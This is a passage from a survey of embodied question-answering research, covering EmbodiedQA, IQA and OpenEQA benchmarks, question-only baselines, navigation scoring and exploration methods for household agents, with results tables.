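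|---|---|---|
| Agent, imitation only | 0.46 / 1.50 / 2.74 | 3.09 / 3.13 / 3.25 |
| Agent, after reinforcement learning | 1.67 / 2.19 / 2.86 | 3.13 / 2.99 / 3.22 |
| People steering the agent | 0.81 / 0.81 / 0.81 | not applicable |
| Shortest path | ends at the target | 3.21 / 3.21 / 3.21 |

The people, whom Das and colleagues tested on only part of the questions, picked a single answer, so they have no rank.

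In the first row, the agent started 10 steps away and ended up closer to the target than the people did, but mostly because it had started close. On average it got only 12 to 16 centimetres nearer, whatever the starting distance, while people starting 50 steps away got 2.85 metres nearer. Reinforcement learning made the agent explore more, but the agent often walked past the target and kept going, and it stopped on its own in less than a third of its runs.

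The ranks are stranger, because an agent that stopped nearly three metres from the object ranked the correct answer about as high as one that the shortest path had led right up to it. In an appendix to the 2017 version of the paper, Das and colleagues also fed the answering module the views from people's routes. The mean rank was 3.51, worse than the 3.26 they give there for shortest paths, even though people are good at finding things. They explain that people stop as soon as they can tell the answer, often with a cluttered view, whereas the answering module had learned from pictures in which the object filled most of the frame. They add that a shortest path may not end at the best angle. Both explanations are plausible, but a simpler one is that the answers didn't depend much on the pictures.

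### Answering without seeing the house

Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) tested that possibility in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*. They measured how well systems could guess answers from the question alone, without seeing the environment. The best of these question-only baselines, a "bag of words", averages numerical representations of the words in the question, ignoring their order, and uses the result to pick an answer. Another, little more than a lookup table, finds the same question in the training set, or the one that shares the most words with it, and gives that question's most common answer.

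By then, *Neural Modular Control for Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2018) had introduced a stronger agent to compare with. Instead of single moves, its planner chooses subgoals that a person can read, such as "exit room", "find room: living room" and "find object: sofa". A separate network carries out each kind of subgoal. The table gives the percentage of questions each system answered correctly.

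| System | 10 steps away | 30 steps away | 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner-controller, imitation only | 48.5 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Planner-controller, with reinforcement learning | 50.2 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| Neural Modular Control, imitation only | 43.1 | 42.0 | 38.7 |
| Neural Modular Control, with reinforcement learning | 53.6 | 46.2 | 44.3 |
| Question only, bag of words | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
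| Question only, lookup | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |

The bag-of-words model beat every agent when the agents started 30 or 50 steps from the object. Only the best agent beat it from 10 steps away, where the object is often in view from the start.

These percentages aren't comparable with the ranks in the CVPR paper. That paper describes 5,281 questions, but the public version of the dataset, which Anand and colleagues used, has 8,985 because the colour labels had changed. It also reports the average rank of the correct answer, not how often that answer came first. The comparison within the table is fairer because Das, Gkioxari and colleagues had rerun the older agent's published code on the new version, and Anand and colleagues took the agents' scores from them.

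Guessing worked mainly because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, although the test houses were new. A system could memorize the most common answer to each repeated question, and even after the entropy filter, many questions had one answer that was clearly the most common. Always giving the most common answer in the whole dataset scored only 17 percent, so the baselines were exploiting patterns in particular questions. The bag-of-words baseline did much worse on questions about what is on or next to an object, scoring 9 percent. These questions made up only about 2 percent of the training set, and their answers vary more.

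Anand and colleagues also tested how much a perfect navigator would help by giving the answering module the last five pictures from the ideal route. It got 55.9 percent right, or 56.5 percent with the bag of words as its question encoder, only about six points more than the best guessing. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) found a bigger difference in *Shifting the Baseline*, with 64.0 percent for ideal views and 48.8 percent for the question alone. Good views helped in both studies, but the agents seldom got them. That may be why looking around left them worse off than guessing. The answering module had learned from close-ups of the target, and a navigator that stopped in the wrong room gave it five pictures that didn't show the target.

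### Do navigation scores separate the systems?

Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019) replied in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* that researchers should stop judging agents by their answers alone. An agent that answers correctly from the far side of the house is right for the wrong reason, and they showed a case in which the planner-controller agent did this. They proposed also scoring navigation by how much closer the agent gets to the target.

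The systems do differ on this measure. From 50 steps away, the two agents with reinforcement learning got 1.51 and 1.70 metres closer. For the question-only system, which can't navigate, Wu and colleagues list the result of random movement, which ended 0.44 metres further away. They also built a simpler agent, with a single network for navigation and no reinforcement learning. They trained its navigation and answering together, and gradually replaced the ideal views in the answering module's training with those the navigator reached. This agent got 2.36 metres closer and answered 47.3 percent of questions correctly, which was better than the earlier agents from that distance but below the bag of words.

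This is a reasonable reply, since a household robot shouldn't guess. But getting closer to the car shows that the agent understood "car" only if it would have gone elsewhere when asked about a piano. Thomason and colleagues tested something close to this by training the planner-controller navigator without the question. They measured how far from the target it ended and how close it came at any point, from three starting distances. In five of these six comparisons, the navigator without the question did as well as the full agent or slightly better. From 50 steps away, both ended 8.83 metres from the target on average. These results make it hard to believe that the agent had grounded the question in actions.

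Wijmans, Datta and colleagues (2019), several of whom had worked on the original paper, found that an agent can approach an object it isn't looking for largely because of how the test begins. As they explain in *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception*, the test program puts the agent at a random place and then walks it along the shortest path until 10, 30 or 50 steps remain. When the agent takes over, it is usually already facing the right way.

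In Wijmans and colleagues' version of the task, which used scans of real homes, an agent that only moved forward was hard to beat. Collisions with objects even made it stop in sensible places. Random movement also worked well, because left and right turns tend to cancel out and the agent could not step backwards. Giving the navigator the question made no large difference, although most questions named the room to go to. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that imitation learning is the cause, because an agent that has seen only perfect paths never learns to explore or correct a mistake.

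The comparison by Wu and colleagues did not include an agent that only moves forward. Their scores show that their own agent was clearly a better navigator than the earlier ones, but not how much of that skill depended on the question.

Another remedy is to change the questions. *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) pairs each question with two places where the answers differ, so the question alone doesn't give away the answer. (IQUAD V1, another dataset from 2018, had already partly done this by randomizing its scenes.) The places were built in the video game Minecraft, and the questions came from conversations between players. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 50.7 percent right without pictures, which is chance, and 82.7 percent with screenshots from a person's route. Because the model didn't choose the route, the result shows that the questions require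 looking but doesn't show that the model can explore. This comparison would be hard to repeat with current models on EQA v1, because the houses it depends on are no longer available.

### What this means for the two claims

EmbodiedQA gives the diagnostic claim very little support. Researchers learned from the agents' failures that the test repeated its training questions, that it started agents facing the target, and that imitating shortest paths is a poor way to learn to explore. None of these studies traced a failure to a missing piece of everyday knowledge. The original paper gave the commonly cited example, that cars are usually in garages, before any agent had failed for lack of it.

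Neural Modular Control came closest to letting an observer tell whether an agent failed because it lacked knowledge or because it navigated badly. If an agent looking for a car chose the subgoal "find room: bathroom", it evidently didn't know where cars are kept. If it chose the garage and then got stuck in a doorway, the problem was navigation. Das, Gkioxari and colleagues note that the subgoals reveal what the agent is trying to do, but they used them to train and compare agents, not to look for gaps in what the agents knew.

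Practice through reinforcement learning raised Neural Modular Control's accuracy from 38.7 to 44.3 percent at a distance of 50 steps, in houses it had never seen. But to support the acquisition claim, the agents also had to beat the two question-only systems, and at that distance they scored lower than both. What the planner-controller agent learned about getting around a house also seems to have had little to do with the words in the question.

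Wu and colleagues also let their agent practise in the test houses. They added up to five unfamiliar objects, such as a mailbox and a tripod, and trained the agent on questions about their colours and on the shortest paths to them. Starting 50 steps from its real targets, the agent then got 3.39 metres closer to them, compared with 2.36 without the practice. Its accuracy rose by only a point and a half, to 48.8 percent. Such practice would be useful for a robot in a new home, but much of what the agent gained was probably knowledge of one particular house, not commonsense knowledge it could use in others.

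The question-only systems didn't acquire much common sense either. Thomason and colleagues note that half of the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" are grey. A system that has learned this has learned which colors House3D's designers chose, and would do badly in a house with white bathtubs.

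## Interactive question answering: opening and searching before answering

An EmbodiedQA agent can walk up to a fridge but can't open it, so it can't look inside to answer "Is there lettuce in the fridge?" In *IQA*, Gordon, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017) proposed interactive question answering (IQA), a task made up of such questions. It is a form of embodied question answering in which the agent must also change its environment, here by opening and closing objects.

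An agent can't tell whether there is lettuce in a closed fridge just by looking around. It has to open the fridge, and that takes knowledge that a question about lettuce doesn't state. The agent has to know that a closed fridge can contain things it can't see, and that fridges and drawers open but tables don't. It also helps to know where people usually keep things, since lettuce is more likely to be in the fridge than in a drawer.

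The agent must also judge when it has searched enough. It can answer yes to "Is there bread in the room?" as soon as it sees a loaf, but to answer no, it must check every place where bread could be, including the closed ones.

### A simulator with doors that open

Gordon and colleagues used a simulator that Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues (2017) describe in *AI2-THOR*. Artists modelled its 120 kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms by hand from photographs. An agent can open a microwave, slice a loaf or turn on a tap. Some objects, such as fridges, sinks and tabletops, are "receptacles" that can have other objects in or on them. Actions have preconditions, so a command to open the microwave fails if the agent is too far away. A randomizer can move objects between runs.

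Many later projects reused AI2-THOR, including PIGLeT and *Embodied-Reasoner* (2025). PIGLeT transfers knowledge from simulated interaction to language. In *Embodied-Reasoner*, an agent searches for objects, such as a keychain, that may be inside a container.

In IQA, the agent opens things with a single command, which the simulator applies to the openable object nearest the centre of the agent's view. The agent never has to find a handle or work out whether to pull or slide.

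### Changing the kitchen behind the question

The questions come from IQUAD V1, which has 25,600 training questions of each of three types. Existence questions ask whether something is in the room, counting questions ask how many there are (from zero to three), and spatial questions ask whether one thing is in or on another. All are generated from templates with a 70-word vocabulary. The agent trains in 25 kitchens, and the main test has 1,920 questions in five kitchens it has never seen. The Allen Institute for AI lists 4,320 test questions because it also counts those set in new arrangements of the training kitchens.

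Each question in IQUAD V1 comes with several arrangements of the movable objects, chosen so that every possible answer is correct in some of them. The answer to "Is there lettuce in the fridge?" is yes in half the arrangements and no in the other half, so guessing does not help. EmbodiedQA instead used an entropy filter to drop questions that were too easy to guess.

This is a drawback for anyone interested in common sense. Gordon and colleagues say the variety prevents models from memorizing rules like "apples are always in the fridge". But they also list "apples are often in the fridge", a sensible belief, among the things their agent should learn. In IQUAD V1, an agent that answered the lettuce question from knowledge of real fridges would do no better than chance. Such knowledge could at most help the agent decide where to look first.

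### How the agent searches

Gordon and colleagues' agent, the Hierarchical Interactive Memory Network (HIMN), has a planner that decides what to do next and five other components that do it:

- The navigator goes to a spot the planner has picked, using a standard shortest-path search and correcting its map of obstacles on the way.
- The scanner turns the camera up, down, left or right.
- The detector recognizes objects in each new picture and estimates how far away they are.
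- The manipulator opens or closes the object in front of the agent.
- The answerer gives the answer, which ends the episode.

At each decision, the planner chooses among 32 commands: 25 destinations in a five-by-five grid in front of the agent, four camera directions, open, close, and answer. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct answer, smaller rewards for seeing more of the room, and penalties for wrong answers, wasted time, and impossible commands.

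The agent keeps a map of what it has seen in the room, divided into squares. For each square, the map records how likely each kind of object is to be there, whether the agent can walk there, and whether it has already looked there or tried to go there. The agent can write only to squares near its current position, so looking at the sink can't overwrite what it recorded about the fridge hundreds of steps earlier. The planner can read the map but not change it.

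In one recorded episode, the question is "Is there bread in the room?" The agent starts by giving yes and no about equal probability. As it moves around the kitchen table and sees no bread, the probability of no slowly rises. At step 39, the detector recognizes bread and adds it to the map, but the planner doesn't react yet because the navigator is still in control, on its way to a destination. At step 45, the navigator arrives and returns control to the planner, which reads the map and decides to answer. The probability of yes jumps to nearly 100 percent.

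The agent didn't need to open anything in this episode. To answer the lettuce question, the planner would also have had to send the agent to within a metre of the fridge, turn the camera towards it, open it and look inside.

### How often it was right

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. All rows are for new kitchens except the one that says otherwise.

| System | Existence | Counting | Spatial |
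|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Single controller, perfect object detection | 48.6 | 24.5 | 49.8 |
| HIMN | 68.5 | 30.4 | 58.7 |
| HIMN, training kitchens with objects rearranged | 73.7 | 36.3 | 60.7 |
| HIMN, perfect detection | 86.6 | 35.3 | 70.9 |
| HIMN, perfect detection and navigation | 88.6 | 48.4 | 72.5 |
| The same, but planner not given the question | 50.0 | 24.5 | 50.3 |
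| The same, but no training on which commands are possible | 49.8 | 24.8 | 50.0 |
| People (small sample) | 90 | 80 | 90 |

The single controller is one network that picks every action and has no map. It did no better than chance even when the simulator identified the objects in view for it. Gordon and colleagues suspect that it never learned when to answer and had no incentive to retain what it saw.

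HIMN did best on existence questions, many of which an agent can answer by walking around. On spatial questions, which include the one about the lettuce, it was less than nine points above chance, partly because its map is flat. As Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, HIMN can't distinguish an object inside a container from one on top of it. The agent therefore had no good way to record containment, which is much of what IQA involves beyond looking. HIMN was also slow, averaging 318 steps on existence questions, compared with 58 for people.

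Every score fell to chance when the planner didn't receive the question. Training seems to have failed altogether. These agents answered existence questions after about 150 steps instead of 620, and the agents with no training on possible commands also fell to chance, although their planner did receive the question. Gordon and colleagues instead take the result to show that the planner uses the question to decide where to go, since a planner without a question about the fridge has no reason to open it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the answerer still received the question, and a planner that simply toured the room would come across much of the bread and fruit that existence questions ask about.

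During training, the planner predicts at every decision which of its 32 commands would work, and the simulator corrects it on all of them, including those it doesn't try. With this training, 6 to 7 percent of HIMN's actions on each type of question were impossible, not far from the rate for people. Without it, more than half were, even with perfect detection and navigation. So the agent did learn what it could do from where it stood, but it learned this more from the simulator's corrections than from trying things out.

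### Removing the pictures or the question

Thomason and colleagues tested how much a system could guess on IQUAD V1, as they had on EmbodiedQA. To separate answering from searching, they gave the answerer a map of every object in the kitchen. They also turned some of the questions into a navigation test, in which a simpler agent had to reach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave. The table shows success rates in percent.

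| Input | Answering, new kitchens | Navigation, training kitchens | Navigation, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and question | 88.3 | 77.7 | 18.1 |
| Vision only | 43.5 | 35.6 | 7.5 |
| Question only | 41.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Most common answer, or random moves | 41.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Rearranging the kitchens worked for answering, since models given only the question did no better than chance, unlike in EmbodiedQA. The 88.3 percent also shows that answering is fairly easy once the searching is done. HIMN with perfect detection and navigation averaged 69.9 percent over the three question types. The comparison is rough because the two answerers were trained differently, but much of the gap probably comes from places HIMN never checked.

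The navigation results are less encouraging. Unlike the EmbodiedQA navigator, this agent used the question, since it succeeded more than twice as often with it as without it. But its success rate fell from 77.7 to 18.1 percent in new kitchens, so it had mostly learned where things were in the 25 rooms it trained in.

Researchers still need to run such checks. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested a small vision-language model in multi-room houses simulated in AI2-THOR. The model didn't reach its target in any of 200 episodes and moved only about a metre on average, yet it answered 45.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. It scored 45.4 percent without any pictures and 57.4 percent with pictures from a route that reached the target.

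### Knowledge of kitchens or a search routine?

HIMN lost only two to six points in new kitchens, so some of what it learned was reusable. Most of this seems to have been a search routine of covering the room, keeping track of what it had seen, and searching longer when asked to count. Gordon and colleagues don't report whether the agent tried the fridge before the drawers when looking for an apple. Doing so would have been a sign that it knew where people keep apples.

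A follow-up suggests that the routine didn't have to be learned. In *What Should I Do Now?*, Gordon, Fox and Farhadi (2019) gave an agent a conventional planning program with hand-written rules, such as that an object must be closed and within reach before the agent can open it. The goal, also written by hand, was to find the object or check every place it could be. Averaged over the three question types, this agent got 56.9 percent right in new kitchens, compared with 52.5 for HIMN. A version called HIP-RL, which learned when to use the planning program and when to explore, reached 66.0 percent and needed about a quarter as many high-level decisions in training as HIMN.

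The researchers therefore supplied the knowledge that things may be behind closed doors and that answering "no" requires checking behind all of them. They left knowledge of where objects are likely to be for future work. This is poor support for the acquisition claim, and the 70-word templates gave the agent little chance to understand any sentence better through practice.

The diagnostic claim has slightly more support here than it had with EmbodiedQA. The flat map's failure to distinguish "in" from "on" is a specific gap, although it was already clear without an agent that the distinction matters. Other failures came from perception. HIP-RL's detector had trouble recognizing cabinets and drawers in new kitchens, because each one appears in only one room, so the agent left many of them unchecked.

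### Newer models and hidden objects

Later systems get their knowledge of where people keep things from language models. For *Break Out the Silverware*, Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman (2025) collected 100 examples from real kitchens, each pairing a photograph with an item the owner kept out of sight. Their system describes every visible drawer and cabinet with phrases such as "wider than tall" or "close to the sink", then uses a language model to predict which one contains the item. *O-STaR* (2026) uses a language model to list the three pieces of furniture most likely to contain an item, then uses the position of a handle to tell a drawer from a door and to determine which way a door swings.

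People looking at Levi Richter and colleagues' photographs picked the right container only about 30 percent of the time. The average photograph showed 19 containers, so this is much better than chance. But it means that even an adult's common sense about kitchens mostly helps them decide where to look first, and they would still have to open several doors.

Current models vary a lot in how much they search before answering. In *MG-VQA*, Bhat, Uy and colleagues (2026) gave eight vision-language models a simulated robot arm and 600 questions about cluttered tables, such as what is under a bowl. From a picture alone, the models averaged 36.2 percent, barely above the 32.7 percent for a fixed guessing strategy. When they could grasp and push things, the average rose to 56.8 percent. GPT 6 Astra reached 83.0 percent, largely because it kept searching and looked again after a failed grasp, while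 Claude Opus 4.8 reached 41.5 percent and often answered without moving anything.

Counting things in closed containers remains hard. In Hong, Liu and colleagues' *ESI-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 got 22.5 percent of such questions right when it chose its own actions and 67.5 percent when it saw the views from an ideal sequence of actions. People got 42.5 and 77.5 percent in the same two conditions. Guessing is a problem here too, because over all six kinds of counting task, a model given only the question scored 24.3 percent, slightly more than the 22.6 percent Gemini 3.1 averaged by exploring.

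Bhat and colleagues also found a mistake of the kind the diagnostic claim predicts. They had GPT 6 Astra study how the models behaved and design 40 harder scenes, some with small things under flat, widely spaced objects. The five models they tested got between 17.5 and 27.5 percent right. One, Kimi K3, reasoned that flat boxes and DVD cases "cannot hide cubes underneath in any meaningful way". This specific false belief about everyday objects came to light because an agent acted on it.

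A full test of the diagnostic claim would correct the belief and see whether the failures stopped. Bhat and colleagues did something similar on their ordinary scenes when they advised two models to move objects that might be hiding something. Kimi K3 improved from 56.7 to 61.8 percent with the advice, and to 66.0 percent when the advice was repeated at every turn. Opus 4.8 improved from 41.5 to 44.0 percent with the advice, but scored 41.5 percent again when it was repeated. Opus 4.8 moved objects more often after the advice but gained little from what it uncovered.

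## OpenEQA: open-ended questions and vision-language models

The EmbodiedQA and IQA agents had to learn nearly everything about homes from the simulated rooms they trained in. By 2024, researchers could start instead from a pretrained vision-language model, which can infer from a photograph of an unfamiliar house that a doorway probably leads to a bedroom.

This changed what researchers could ask. Earlier questions had mostly been about things like the colour of a sofa. In *Explore until Confident*, Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024) give the example "what time is it now?", which a robot can answer by finding a clock. The question doesn't mention a clock, but the model has already learned from its training data that clocks show the time.

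### Questions written by people

Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues (2024) built *OpenEQA*, the main test of this period. They showed people recorded tours of real homes and offices and asked them to write questions as if they were using an AI assistant there. Two other people checked each question and its answer. The test has 1,636 questions in seven categories, covering more than 180 places.

| Category | Question | Reference answer |
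|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects | What is left of the kitchen pass through? | A bicycle |
| Recognizing attributes | What color is the kitchen backsplash? | Black |
| Recognizing states | Is the microwave door propped open? | No |
| Locating objects | Where is the checkers board? | Entryway table |
| Spatial reasoning | Can another cookie jar fit on the cookie jar shelf? | Yes |
| Functional reasoning | Where can I store the house key? | The lockbox on the door |
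| World knowledge | Does this house have forced air heating? | No |

The last two categories are the most interesting for commonsense knowledge. To answer the question about the key, an agent has to see the lockbox and know what people use one for. To answer the heating question, it needs something closer to encyclopedic knowledge, such as the fact that forced-air heating blows warm air through vents, so that it knows to look for vents.

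OpenEQA has two versions. In the memory version, the agent answers from the recorded tour, as an assistant in smart glasses might. In the active version, which uses 557 of the questions, the agent starts where the tour began, in a simulated scan of the home, and has to explore for itself. It can only move around, so it can't open a closed fridge to see what is inside.

### Turning grades into a score

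Open-ended answers are harder to mark than answers from a fixed list. Majumdar and colleagues have a language model, GPT-4, compare each answer with the reference answer and grade it from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct). For *N* answers with grades *g*, the score is

*C* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*g* − 1)/4 × 100%.

Suppose an agent answers three questions. It says the checkers board is "on the entryway table" and gets a 5, says the house key is "in a box" and gets a 3, and wrongly says the microwave door is open and gets a 1. These grades convert to 100, 50 and 0 percent, so the agent's average score is 50 percent.

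In the active version, a second score also accounts for route length. It multiplies each answer's value by *l*/max(*p*, *l*), where *p* is the number of steps the agent took and *l* the number in a reference route known to show enough to answer the question. If every reference route has 40 steps and the agent took 80 for the checkers board and 30 for the key, the first answer drops to 50 percent and the second stays at 50. The average is then 33 percent. The score can't exceed 100 percent, because the formula gives no extra credit for beating the reference route, though Majumdar and colleagues remark that it could in theory, since the reference routes aren't the shortest possible.

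GPT-4's grading seems sound. On 300 answers, its grades had a rank correlation of 0.91 with human grades, close to the 0.91 to 0.93 between human graders.

### The scores in 2024

| System | Memory version | Active version | Active, weighted by route |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.8 | 85.1 | not applicable |
| GPT-4V, given frames from the tour | 49.6 | 41.8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4, given captions of the frames | 43.6 | 38.1 | 7.0 |
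| GPT-4, given a list of objects and their positions | 36.5 | 34.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4, given only the question | 33.5 | 35.5 | not applicable |
| LLaMA-2, given only the question | 28.3 | 29.0 | not applicable |

GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model that could accept images, answered only a sample of the questions because of limits on its use. LLaMA-2 was an openly available language model from Meta.

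Without any visual input, GPT-4 got two thirds of GPT-4V's score on the memory version. The question-only baselines for EmbodiedQA had learned to guess from that dataset's training questions. GPT-4 had no such training set here, so its score reflects general knowledge of homes plus some lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions.

The scores of the systems given visual information also partly reflect guessing. These agents often replied that they didn't have enough information, which would have counted as wrong, so Majumdar and colleagues substituted the answer that the corresponding language model gave without visual information. Some of the GPT-4 agents abstained up to 55 percent of the time.

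The agents did best on functional reasoning, averaging 45.6 percent, and comparatively well on world knowledge. They did worst on locating objects and spatial reasoning. Majumdar and colleagues explain that the easier categories call for common sense, which large models are good at. In 2019, Storks and colleagues expected practical tasks to expose missing commonsense knowledge, but the agents did best on the questions that most depended on it.

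The scores in the last column are very low because these agents travelled several times further than necessary, exploring the whole home in the same way whatever the question was.

### Guessing where to look

Ren and colleagues use the model's knowledge to avoid such wandering. Their robot maps which parts of the floor are free, occupied or unexplored. It looks for frontiers, where explored space meets unexplored space. A simple robot would pick a frontier at random.

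Ren and colleagues instead mark three points on the free floor in the robot's current picture with the letters A, B and C, and ask the vision-language model two questions. The first question is which of the three directions to explore to answer the user's question. The probability the model gives each letter is that point's local value, *L*. The second question is whether any direction in the picture is worth exploring, and the probability of "yes" is the global value, *G*. The robot needs *G* because *L* only compares points within one picture, and even the best direction in a bathroom, for example, may not be worth exploring.

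The robot then stores exp(*aL* + *bG*) on its map for each point, where *a* and *b* set how much weight it gives the model. If both are 3, a point with *L* = 0.7 gets a value about six times as high as a point in the same picture with *L* = 0.1. The robot picks its next frontier at random, with a higher chance of picking frontiers that have high values at or just beyond them.

In one example, the question is "Is the gray curtain pulled down in the bedroom?" The robot is looking at a living room and can see part of a nightstand through a door. The model chooses the door, while CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with words, chooses the sofa. Here a robot does much the same reasoning that Das and colleagues wanted from their agent when they asked about the car.

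It also saved steps. After 20 to 30 percent of the allowed steps, the robot pulled ahead of one that ignored the question. The advantage disappeared when Ren and colleagues left out either *L* or *G*. When the robot relied too much on the model, it started quickly but then spent too long in places the model had wrongly recommended.

### Knowing when to stop

Ren and colleagues found that the model was often very sure of its answer when the robot was facing an empty wall, so a high probability for one answer is not enough reason to stop. They also ask the model whether it is confident about answering from the current view, and use the probability of "yes" as a measure of relevance, *R*. An answer to which the model gives probability *p* scores *R* × (*p* − 1).

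This score is between −1 and 0, and it gets close to −1 only when the view is relevant and the answer looks unlikely. The robot rules out any answer whose score falls below a threshold and stops when only one is left.

Suppose the threshold is −0.6 and the question is whether the dishwasher is open. When the robot faces a wall, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, but *R* is only 0.1. "No" scores 0.1 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.09, which is above the threshold, so the robot keeps it as a possible answer. In the kitchen, *R* is 0.9 and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2. "Yes" scores 0.9 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.72, which is below the threshold, so the robot rules it out and stops with the answer "no".

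Ren and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a known error rate. They run the robot on 300 questions with known answers and record the lowest score the right answer receives in each run. If they want to keep the right answer in at least 60 percent of new runs, they choose the threshold that would have kept it in 181 of the 300, slightly more than 60 percent to allow for the limited sample.

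The rule's guarantee holds only if the new homes and questions come from the same distribution as the 300. The guarantee can also be weak. Ren and colleagues set the level at 50 percent for their tests on a real robot.

In simulation, the robot needed about 71 percent of its allowed steps to answer 58 percent of the questions correctly with the calibrated rule. With a simple threshold on *R*, it needed 85 percent. On the real robot, both rules answered four of six questions correctly, and the calibrated one took fewer steps. In the two failures, the robot had found the right view, but the model misread it. For example, it gave the wrong answer while looking at elevators with a "2" on the sign. Most of the failures in simulation also came from misreading the right view.

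### Remembering the house

A vision-language model has no map of its own and answers from the pictures it is given. One approach is to give it every picture available. *BridgeEQA* (2025) notes that this has been a strong baseline on several tests. It probably works less well with large collections, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input.

Another solution is a scene graph, in which each object is a node and labelled links record relations such as "on" or "next to". *GraphEQA* (Saxena, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024) builds one while the robot explores and keeps some images relevant to the question alongside it. A graph is compact but omits some information. *3D-Mem* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is there enough room to place a coffee table in front of the armchair?" The empty space is easy to see in a photograph but hard to work out from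 the furniture sizes and positions in a graph.

Yang and colleagues' program therefore stores a house as a small set of pictures that together show every object the agent has detected. It starts with all the objects in one group and looks for a picture that shows them all. If there isn't one, it splits the group in two by position and tries again with the larger part. If several pictures show the whole group, it keeps the one that shows the most objects. For a bed, a lamp, a sink and a mirror, it would probably find no picture of all four, split them into a bedroom pair and a bathroom pair, and keep one picture of each.

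The agent also keeps a picture of each frontier. At every step, the model looks at both kinds of picture and chooses either to answer or to go to one of the frontiers. When there are too many pictures, the program first gives the model a list of every object type found so far, and the model ranks the ones relevant to the question. The program then drops the pictures that contain none of the top few. The model's everyday knowledge therefore determines both where the agent goes and what it recalls.

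*Hypothesis Graph Refinement* (2026) adds guesses about unexplored areas to a scene graph and checks them when the agent gets there. This could be useful for the diagnostic claim, because every wrong guess is a recorded belief about homes that was false in at least one of them. Researchers would still have to separate the wrong guesses caused by unusual houses from those caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. *Hierarchical Floorplan-Guided Vision-Language Exploration for Embodied Question Answering* (2026) reduces the need to guess by giving the agent a floorplan.

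### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Researchers report results for many later systems on HM-EQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions that Ren and colleagues made with GPT-4V and then filtered by hand. In one question, the user has been playing pool with friends and asks whether they left any cues on the table. An agent's step limit is three times the square root of the floor area in square metres, or 30 steps for 100 square metres. The table includes *FAST-EQA* (2026) and two of the strongest recent systems, presented in *EmbodiedBrain* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *ASENA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

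| System | Year | Correct answers (%) | Share of allowed steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Mem | 2024 | 50.4 | 0.63 |
| Explore until Confident | 2024 | 58.4 | 0.52 |
| GraphEQA | 2024 | 63.5 | 0.20 |
| FAST-EQA | 2026 | 69.2 | 0.65 |
| EmbodiedBrain | 2026 | 77.6 | 0.20 |
| ASENA | 2026 | 81.2 | 0.25 |

In two and a half years, accuracy rose by 23 points and agents came to need about half as much exploration. It is hard to say how much of this came from better memories, because the newer systems also use far better vision-language models. Du and colleagues tested one part of memory by removing the pictures their agent had chosen to save. Its accuracy fell from 77.6 to 73.8 percent, a real effect but a small one compared with the rise since 2024.

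About 42 percent of HM-EQA's questions ask whether something is present or what state it is in. If all of those have only two real options, random guessing would also get about 35 percent of all the questions right. A language model given no pictures might do better, but neither Du and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues include one in their comparisons.

*Hypothesis Graph Refinement* includes a baseline that answers without seeing the home for the active version of OpenEQA. On a 184-question subset, GPT-4o scored 35.9 percent under this condition, compared with 46.9 for Ren and colleagues' method and 55.9 for *Hypothesis Graph Refinement*. When scores were weighted by route efficiency, *Hypothesis Graph Refinement* scored 45.0, Ren and colleagues' method 23.4, and the best agent in Majumdar and colleagues' original tests 7.5. Agents have therefore improved much more at going to the right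 place than at answering once they are there.

Du and colleagues also sorted 160 failures from question answering and three other kinds of task by cause. The agent picked out the wrong object or place in 39 percent of them, and searched or planned badly in 36 percent. Du and colleagues had no label for missing everyday knowledge, so the 36 percent could include some failures caused by it. For example, an agent that looked for a toaster in the bathroom would presumably be counted as planning badly.

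### Where am I?

Most of these agents don't have to work out their own position, because other software tracks it and draws the map. *SAW-BENCH* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested what models can do without that help. People wearing smart glasses recorded 786 videos while walking around places such as courtyards, car parks and classrooms. The models answered 2,071 multiple-choice questions about where the wearer was and how they had moved. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the blind baseline, in which the model gets the question and the options but no video.

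| Task | People | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, no video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the wearer is standing | 94.0 | 48.5 | 45.5 | 38.0 |
| Direction of the start from the end, or the reverse | 89.4 | 41.1 | 25.8 | 23.0 |
| Shape of the route | 97.6 | 64.8 | 50.6 | 36.6 |
| How to get back | 93.0 | 61.6 | 45.0 | 24.0 |
| What has changed in the scene | 88.5 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 38.0 |
| Whether an action is possible | 79.0 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 54.3 |
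| All questions | 91.6 | 53.9 | 41.0 | 31.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the 23 models tested, though newer models have since overtaken all of them. Always choosing the most common answer would score 29.6 percent, so GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing from its general knowledge. General knowledge helps much more on OpenEQA, which makes sense because someone who knows a lot about homes can guess where the toaster is, but not whether the person in the video turned left.

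GPT-5.2 scored only about ten points higher with the video than without it. When it read a description of the video instead, it did no better than the blind baseline, which suggests that ordinary captions leave out most of the information needed to answer these questions.

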